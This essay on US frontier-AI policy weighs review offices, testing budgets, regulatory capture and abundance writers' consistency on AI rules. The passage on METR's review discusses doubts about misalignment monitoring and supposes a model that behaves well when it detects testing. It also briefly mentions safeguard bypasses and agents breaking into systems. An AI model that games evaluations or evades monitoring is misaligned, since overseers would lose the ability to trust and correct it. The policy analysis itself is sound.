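CAISI's lack of authority became obvious in June. It appears to have tested Fable only days before the export-control order took the model offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision. According to Transformer, the order came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and David Sacks. The people who understood the model didn't make the decision, which is the reverse of what Pahlka or Klein would want.

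The order Trump had signed ten days earlier didn't fix this. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary review in consultation with three other offices, including CAISI's parent institute. The NSA director uses a classified test to decide which models the review covers. Officially, nobody has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to release, so the order names no one to do it.

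IFP, a think tank that works on speeding up science and innovation, argues that "readiness requires state capacity" and that $15 million is too little for what the Trump administration itself has asked CAISI to do. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, also calls superintelligence a question of national readiness. Neil Chilson counted six frontier model releases in three months, and at that rate developers would release about 24 a year. With $15 million, CAISI could spend about $625,000 on each model if it did nothing else. With $100 million, it could spend about $4.2 million on each, which is still only about 4 percent of the training cost at which California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied.

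### Thirty days or six months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 153 days later. The table shows how much of those 153 days a review of Fable 5 would have taken if it had started on 9 June and Fable 5.2 had still come out on 9 November. The first three review lengths come from *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, the June order allows up to 30, and a rejected draft allowed 90.

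| Length of review | Share of the 153 days | Days left as the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 139 |
| 30 days | 20% | 123 |
| 90 days | 59% | 63 |
| 180 days | 118% | None |

With a 180-day review, Fable 5.2 would have been ready 27 days before officials had finished reviewing Fable 5. If every version had to wait equally long, the public would always be more than one version behind the company. This would also be a safety problem, because officials would be examining a model that the developer had already replaced internally, and they would know least about the replacement, which is the model most likely to surprise them.

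The public may wait slightly longer than 30 days, because under the June order those days come before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners" such as companies that run critical infrastructure. But a 30-day wait isn't obviously worse than what happened without a review. The export-control order removed Fable three days after its launch, when customers had already started to use it, and kept it off the market for weeks.

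At 24 models a year, lengthening reviews from 30 days to 180 would also increase the backlog from about two models to about twelve. Congress sped up drug approval with user fees and deadlines and could do the same here, but part of the time saved would have to come from starting earlier. If testers worked inside the company on half-finished versions of a model, they could run most of their standard tests before the 30-day review began, then use the review to investigate anything that looked odd. For a minor update, they could repeat only the tests on which the model had changed.

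The SAFE AI Act's drafters seem to accept that an office like this takes time to set up, since most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. At its recent pace, Anthropic would make three or four releases in that time. In an essay on AI policy, Amodei worries that governments' early actions are already at least a year out of step with the technology. Preparing for 18 months would widen that gap. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because a law that required tests on its first day would only create a queue. Congress could shorten the delay by funding CAISI to hire now under its existing powers, instead of waiting for a new act to pass.

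### Can the reviewers know the answer?

A fast, well-paid office is useful only if its tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. METR, an independent group, has come closer to trying such tests than anyone else outside the companies, and its results are discouraging.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR had access to nonpublic material and still didn't think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

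METR examined a different claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic held that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing their own aims was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

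So expert reviewers with unusual access reached a reassuring answer because the model wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, an argument that weakens with each new model and will eventually fail. If a law required developers to rule out misalignment before release, an honest reviewer probably couldn't approve any model, and the review would become a ban. If the law required only that reviewers find no evidence of misalignment, most models might pass, including a dangerous one that behaved well when it detected signs of testing.

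Reviewers can test specific abilities more reliably. They can find out whether a model helps a novice with a pathogen, or whether it breaks into a computer network built for the test. Even these tests can mislead if they are run on a small budget. In July the British institute warned that readers of cyber test results should ask how much computing the testers used, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

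Suppose a model succeeds at a certain break-in once in 100 attempts. Testers who try ten times have about a 10 percent chance of seeing it succeed. With 100 attempts the chance is 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. A criminal who can afford 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed at a break-in that testers probably missed in ten. More money for tests therefore lowers the risk of approving a dangerous model, and it need not lengthen the review, because computers can run the attempts at the same time.

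A sensible law would use the review for questions that testers can answer within 30 days, and would not treat a pass as proof that a model is aligned. For misalignment, the law would have to rely more on things an inspector can see, such as whether the company monitors its agents and could shut them down. METR sees only what Anthropic agrees to share, and its October findings on monitoring suggest that an inspector with a legal right of access would be useful.

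### Capture, and the office that never gets built

An office that reviews frontier models could be captured through its staff, because any office good enough to test the models will employ people who have worked for the companies that make them, or hope to. Its instructions can also lead to capture. NIST describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and says it will represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". It's hard to imagine the same staff promoting an American model abroad and failing it in a review at home.

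The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department for a similar reason, possibly to the Department of Energy, War or State. The War Department would be an odd choice, since it is itself a customer for the most powerful models. A simpler protection, which the June publication ban removed, is to let CAISI publish its findings so that rival companies, METR and the British institute can notice if it goes easy on someone.

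Another objection, with plenty of evidence behind it, is that this capable office will never exist, so a law that depends on it would only cause delay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies offer even average specialists. Hiring is also slow. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. When members of the Science Committee tried to authorize something nearer that amount this summer, a House rule of the kind abundance writers criticize limited them to $20 million, a ceiling set by another committee.

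States are worse placed than the federal government to review frontier models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* warns that they are taking on AI laws without the expertise that federal agencies and large companies have.

Britain is the best evidence that government could review frontier models well. It built a respected institute within a couple of years, under ordinary democratic politics and for less than the cost of a few miles of motorway. That doesn't prove Congress will do the same, so it would be prudent to tie the law's testing requirements to the staff available. If the reviewing office can test only the four most capable new models each year, the law should require it to test those four and allow the rest to be released untested. A blanket licensing rule lacks this flexibility, because every model must wait until it has been tested.

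Private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, could hire at market salaries. But government would still need its own experts who can tell a rigorous verifier from a lenient one, just as agencies that contract out public works need people who can judge the contractors.

### A "fully loaded bazooka"

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, fears that a review office could work well but serve the wrong people. He made the argument there in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, after Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing without a human decision. The Pentagon could have simply cancelled the contract, but it also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries, according to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast.

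Patel thinks terms like "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a law based on them would give a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs were a mistake, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance. He points out that the Pentagon was already stretching laws that have nothing to do with AI, including one meant to keep Huawei's components out of military hardware and another from the Korean War.

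Events since then have made his fear look more justified. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge of CAISI, and Transformer attributes this partly to hostility towards Anthropic. In August the White House declined to publish its framework for reviewing models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a new task force on AI policy that reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff.

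But all of this happened without a frontier AI law. Officials who want to punish a developer already have other tools, and Patel lists federal contracts, antitrust enforcement and permits for the power plants that data centres need. He takes that as a reason not to give officials more power, but it's at least as good a reason to put legal limits on them. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan and now works with Hammond at the Foundation for American Innovation, drew that conclusion in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the June order. He isn't asking for an FDA for AI, but he notes that the FDA can refuse a drug only for reasons its statute allows, and has to explain its decision in writing and face appeals. Anthropic had none of these protections in June. Ball wants Congress to pass a technocratic law with "real guardrails on both industry and government".

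Whether a law adds to officials' power or limits it depends largely on its wording. To use Patel's example, an official could stretch "threat to national security" to cover a model that criticizes tariffs, but could not stretch "substantially helps an untrained person make a pathogen" that far. Some secrecy is reasonable, since the exact questions in a weapons test could help a terrorist, or help a developer train its model to pass. The government could keep the questions secret but publish the passing score, the result and the reasons for it.

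Such limits won't stop a president who ignores the law or appoints a loyal director, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss agency heads. But the limits would give a developer grounds to challenge a decision in court. Patel concedes that companies struggle to slow down or add safeguards unless their competitors do too. He also concedes that regulation could help with this and that some may be inevitable. He would ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict what the government itself may do with AI. Both are good ideas, but a ban on use works by punishing people afterwards, so it is weakest against attacks that can't be undone.

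### Waiting to see the problem

Ball also argues more generally against acting early. In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, he said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public is supposed to have an impulse and the government to respond to it. His main worry is path dependency, meaning that early rules are hard to change later. He argues that nobody yet knows whether AI companies will end up like utilities selling a commodity or like Standard Oil. A law aimed at rogue AI might entrench a few large companies when concentrated power was the real danger, or hold back the open models that could have balanced them. The institutions that administer the law might also serve the AI industry.

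He doesn't apply this to everything. He expects superintelligence within 20 years, considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat, and thinks government can deal with unlikely catastrophes better than markets can. He has also been reactive himself, as he recommends. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53 a year later, after seeing what models that reason step by step could do.

Ball's argument is strong against detailed rules for models that don't exist yet. It is much weaker against a testing office, which can change its tests every few months and, if it proves useless, costs the public little more than its budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that he expects Congress to show sudden interest in a stronger CAISI once "some scary thing happens". That would be reactive government as Ball describes it, but an office that got its money after a scare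 couldn't have experienced testers right away. In June 2026 officials learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and within days used an export control that took the model away from everyone. Ball complained that they had little time and little technical context.

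## Are abundance writers who support AI rules inconsistent?

Free-market critics say abundance writers who want safety rules for frontier AI have given in to the same fear of change that they condemn in people who block housing. Critics on the left say the abundance movement serves the AI industry.

### Panic

James Pethokoukis, an analyst at AEI, sorts people into "Up Wing" and "Down Wing" by whether they welcome growth and new technology or fear them. He counts supporters of abundance as Up Wingers, so alarm about AI among them bothers him more than it would elsewhere. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), he blames this alarm on an aversion to the risk and disruption of a dynamic economy. He sees that aversion across the political spectrum and thinks it made calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence inevitable. The Abundance Institute, the think tank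 where Neil Chilson works, used similar language in a 2024 paper, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*.

In *AI frontier models as America's new frontier* (August 2026), Pethokoukis accused the "AI safety establishment" of already printing permission slips. He thinks most people who dislike a new data centre worry about electricity, land and water, while professional activists use those worries to attack AI and, ultimately, material progress. That may be true of some activists, but it doesn't describe Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models for a living until he resigned in September. Guessing at people's motives also can't settle whether a rule is good.

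Pethokoukis has a better argument in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’* (2026). He writes that after two decades of slow growth, many Americans assume that anyone else's gain must be their loss, and that frightened people make rash mistakes that could cut off the growth they need. He cites a September poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI could one day destroy humanity. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he explains that he had long doubted that government would do much to delay AI, partly because of political polarization and competition with China. But by late July he was writing that fear of self-improving AI might bring a slowdown.

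His example of a rash mistake is the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, people would lose tools they rely on now because of what later ones might do. The charge of panic is most convincing against this bill, but Klein, Yglesias and Piper have all asked for much less than a permanent ban.

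### Serving the industry

The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* examines the abundance movement's funding and its ties to tech companies. Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who had recently lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, leads Next American Era, a new group that promotes abundance ideas. Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by a co-founder of Facebook, set up a $120 million fund for abundance work, and half the money came from Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe. The movement's 2025 conference gave AI about as much time as housing.

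The Revolving Door Project has collected statements by abundance writers and groups that it thinks reveal their real aims. Thompson hoped AI's demand for energy could be "the horse that pulls the cart of permitting reform". Klein said one aim of *Abundance* was to repair a dysfunctional relationship between liberals and technology. According to Gyauch-Lewis, Marshall Kosloff, who moderated a panel with Thompson, described Klein's part of the book as an attempt to reconcile progressives with Silicon Valley, and Thompson nodded emphatically.

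Almost all of these statements are about technology in general or about building power plants and data centres. Someone can want a data centre approved in six months and also want officials to test the models that run in it, much as a city can approve an airport quickly without lowering the standard for pilots. One item in the Revolving Door Project's list counts against its conclusion that the beneficiaries want less scrutiny. Derek Kaufman, who runs the organizing group Inclusive Abundance, announced that it had joined Americans for Responsible Innovation in asking for more money for AI work at NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. Open Philanthropy's funding is ambiguous evidence too, since the organization has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

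The New Republic's argument about data centres is harder to dismiss. Abundance writers complain about community meetings and public-interest lawsuits, which communities are now using to block or delay tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centres. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI started running a data centre without going through permitting, after more than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. The New Republic treats the air pollution that followed as an example of what happens without the bottlenecks.

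An abundance writer could answer that a limit on toxic emissions, enforced by an inspector, is very different from letting each neighbour sue. But the writer would then have to defend the limit when a data centre breaks it. The New Republic also says the data-centre boom proves that America can build. It proves only that some of the richest companies in the world can. That is roughly what one would expect if delay is expensive, because a charity building flats for homeless people can't wait out a lawsuit the way Musk can.

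Thompson has called it very important to build many data centres in the United States and friendly countries, but he is also alarmed that AI companies keep building what they say they fear. These positions are in tension because more computing power lets the companies build it sooner. He could reply that the data centres will otherwise be built in less friendly countries, or that most of their capacity will serve ordinary users. Either reply might be right, but he would still need some other way to restrain the companies. Local vetoes would be a poor choice for an abundance writer, because county officials who reject a data centre wouldn't know whether it would have trained a dangerous model or handled hospital bookings, and the developer can usually try the next county.

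### The argument in premises

The charge of panic can be put as a short argument:

1. The abundance agenda opposes delaying useful things because of speculative harm.
2. AI safety rules delay useful things because of speculative harm.
3. So anyone who supports the abundance agenda must oppose AI safety rules.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. A writer who supports both abundance and AI rules therefore has to reject a premise or make an exception, and either choice has drawbacks.

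The first premise is too broad. The Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, who agrees with much of the abundance agenda, writes that finding "the right kind of regulation" matters more than how much regulation there is. He would weigh neighbours' concerns about a building without letting them become blanket vetoes. Abundance writers already treat safety rules this way. Many accept fire codes but want to drop the common American requirement that a mid-sized apartment building have two staircases, because they think sprinklers and better materials have made the second one unnecessary.

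Someone who gives this reply has to say what makes a precaution worth the delay it causes, then apply that standard both to AI rules they like and to buildings they like. They will probably have to give up a few AI rules. For example, if their standard rejects requiring a second staircase in apartment buildings, it is hard to defend requiring AI companies to file long reports that nobody reads.

A writer can instead dispute the second premise. The disclosure and audit laws in California and Illinois don't require developers to get an official's approval before releasing a finished model. The harm also isn't entirely speculative, since AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems. This reply is the easiest to defend, but it supports the least regulation. It doesn't support Schiff's licensing bill, and a writer who relies on it should turn against a testing rule if a backlog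 develops. The break-ins are also a much stronger reason to require containment of models during tests than to ban superintelligence.

The last option is to accept both premises as generally true but make an exception for frontier AI, because some of its harms could be irreversible and enormous. This can support rules that delay a release, but it commits the writer to more than the other options do. The writer needs to know at least roughly how likely the catastrophe is, since anyone can describe a terrible one. They also have to make the same exception for equally dangerous technologies, such as laboratory work that makes viruses more contagious, even if that slows down a vaccine. And they have to limit the exception to models that could plausibly cause the catastrophe, which rules out a chatbot that helps people with their tax returns, even if the law classifies it as AI.

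### Would a neighbour get away with it?

A writer can use these replies selectively. One way to check is to imagine a neighbour using the writer's argument for an AI rule to oppose an apartment building. If the writer would reject the argument in the housing case, they need to identify a relevant difference between the two cases, and it has to be one they would also accept from an opponent.

Matthew Yglesias is a fair test case because he has argued for looser zoning since at least his 2012 book *The Rent Is Too Damn High* and now wants steps to prevent a reckless sprint to self-improving AI.

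Some of Yglesias's reasons for worrying about AI would seem weak if a neighbour gave similar ones for opposing a new building. He calls it normal and intuitive to sense that a superior non-human intelligence could be very dangerous. Plenty of people find it just as intuitive that a tower will ruin their street, and he wouldn't let them block it on that basis. He also credits people who have worried about AI for years with foresight about technology and business. A homeowner who bought early in a neighbourhood that became fashionable also showed foresight, but this doesn't make her right about how new flats will affect traffic. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), he mentions that safety advocates gave him mostly bullish advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That is evidence that they understood how fast AI would grow, but it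 is little help in judging whether AI will kill anyone.

In the same column, Yglesias points out that the resources now going into AI wouldn't otherwise sit idle. This answers the fear that a slowdown would cause a recession, but it leaves out the loss to people who would have used a better model. Similarly, if a city refused a housing project, the builders would find other work, but the tenants who needed the flats would still go without.

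He can ask sceptics to argue about the risk itself without inconsistency, provided he also answers neighbours' point about traffic before calling them selfish. But in a zoning dispute, he would put the burden of proof on the person who wants to stop the building, so it should also fall on someone who wants to hold back an AI model.

Yglesias's strongest evidence is that many of the people building AI think it might kill everyone. AI researchers mostly gain from continuing their work, whereas a neighbour who opposes a tower usually gains from stopping it, through a better view or a higher house price. The researchers' warning is more like one from the tower's own engineers, which Yglesias would surely want the city to take seriously.

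In 1978 the structural engineer of the new Citicorp tower in Manhattan calculated that a storm expected about once every 16 years could bring it down if the power failed. Welders reinforced the joints at night while tenants kept using the offices by day. Others could check the engineer's calculation, but the AI researchers have no such calculation to support their warning. It is still a good reason to inspect AI development and fix any problems the inspectors find, but a much weaker reason to stop it indefinitely.

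Yglesias is consistent if the steps he supports amount to checks at the points where the danger would grow, such as when a company wants to let a model design its successor. The abundance view allows a similar check in construction, where an engineer inspects the foundations before the crew adds more floors. He would be inconsistent if he wanted a pause with no stated condition for ending it, based on intuition and the investment record of people who worry about AI.

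### For it in principle

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the opposite complaint. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), he says some writers agree that AI could soon cause a disaster and that narrow rules to prevent one are necessary, but oppose such a rule when a legislature produces it. He names Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, all of whom he admires. Salib is himself sceptical of most AI regulation.

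Housing campaigners will recognize this pattern from zoning hearings, where many opponents support affordable housing but think the proposed building is too tall, on the wrong corner, or in need of another traffic study. Each objection may be reasonable, but the town still ends up with no new flats.

Salib's main example is Frazier's case against the original version of New York's RAISE Act. Frazier argued that the fines might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, and that the attorney general had few resources and would use them badly. He also found terms such as "unreasonable" risk ambiguous, and doubted that there were enough independent auditors. Salib doesn't exactly think these criticisms are wrong, but he objects that most of them would apply to any law, since every regulator has a limited budget and every law contains some vague words.

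He also thinks RAISE and California's SB 1047 did better on these points than most bills. They applied only to companies that spent at least $100 million on training, and they let those companies choose their own precautions. They also barred private lawsuits, which he says reduced the threat of "vexatious NIMBY litigation". He is defending AI legislation by the abundance movement's standards, and on this point he is plainly right.

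In Salib's view, a critic should reject such a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect a legislature to offer it. This is a demanding standard. Suppose an ideal law is worth 100 and the bill on offer is worth 60. If the only alternatives to the bill are the ideal law and no law, defeating it makes sense only if the chance of getting the ideal law is above 60 percent. If the alternatives are the ideal law and a clumsy law that does harm worth 20, the chance has to be above 67 percent. Both figures assume that passing the bill rules out the ideal law. Salib thinks it usually doesn't, because Congress can override a state law later.

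Frazier has a reasonable defence. He never promised to support every bill with the right aim, and someone who thinks fifty states will regulate a national industry badly can consistently wait for Congress to act. He also accepts some government action, since *The AI Future* (2026) asks for "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance" and he has since backed voluntary federal testing. His doubt about auditors concerned a real provision, and the 2028 start for audits in Illinois is a sensible answer to it.

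His complaint about vague terms fits his preference for measurable outcomes, since nobody can measure "unreasonable" risk. But until someone can measure catastrophic risk, that preference rules out nearly every law that requires more than disclosure.

Events since June 2025 mostly support Salib. He predicted that other states might copy a well-drafted law instead of inventing incompatible ones, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois turned out much alike. He also doubted that Congress would act soon, and eighteen months later it has passed nothing. But the governor's amendments removed the part of RAISE he was defending, the duty to prevent unreasonable risks. His charge also no longer fits Ball, who supported SB 53 a few months after Salib wrote.

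Ball's example suggests a fairer way to judge such critics than counting the bills they have opposed. They can say in advance what a bill would need to win their support, and others can check whether they support a bill that meets those conditions. A chance to test Frazier this way should come in the new Congress.

### One person or a coalition?

A person is inconsistent if they hold two beliefs that can't both be true. Two members of a movement can disagree without either being inconsistent, and much of the evidence for both charges is about a movement. Pethokoukis himself belongs to the coalition he is criticizing, at least by Inclusive Abundance's list of organizations, which includes AEI.

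Even if every member is consistent, the group's majority opinions can contradict each other. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three members vote on the argument about speculative harm.

| Member | Should we oppose delay over speculative harm? | Do AI safety rules cause such delay? | Should we oppose AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the rules are panic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
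| Thinks the rules delay very little | Yes | No | No |
| Thinks some delays are worthwhile | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Majorities accept both premises and reject the conclusion, though no member has made a mistake. Pethokoukis is close to the first member. Samuel Hammond, who considers testing and disclosure a light approach, is closer to the second. Klein, who in 2023 wanted developers to meet a standard before releasing a product, was closer to the third. A critic who quotes Hammond on one premise and Klein on the other can make "abundance" look incoherent without showing that either man contradicts himself.

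The abundance coalition is divided over AI rules. The Abundance Institute has urged the White House to override all state AI laws by executive order, and in Reason Chilson called a proposal to halt AI research worldwide "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The Argument, which The New Republic counts as an abundance magazine, published Piper's call to regulate the companies. The New Republic concedes that nothing in abundance thought requires enthusiasm for AI. It reports that Kosloff, master of ceremonies at the 2025 conference, was once asked for the abundance position on AI and answered, "We want nothing to do with that."

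The abundance coalition formed around issues other than AI. Christian Britschgi, who covers housing for Reason, recalls that Thompson hoped in his original 2022 essay to unite the "dynamists" of every political faction behind a larger supply of goods such as housing and health care. Whether someone thinks a city should allow more flats is a very poor guide to whether they think a language model could help make a virus. The coalition could let its members take their own positions on AI and keep working on zoning, as Kosloff seems to prefer, but Inclusive Abundance has made that harder by naming AI as one of the movement's five core policy areas.
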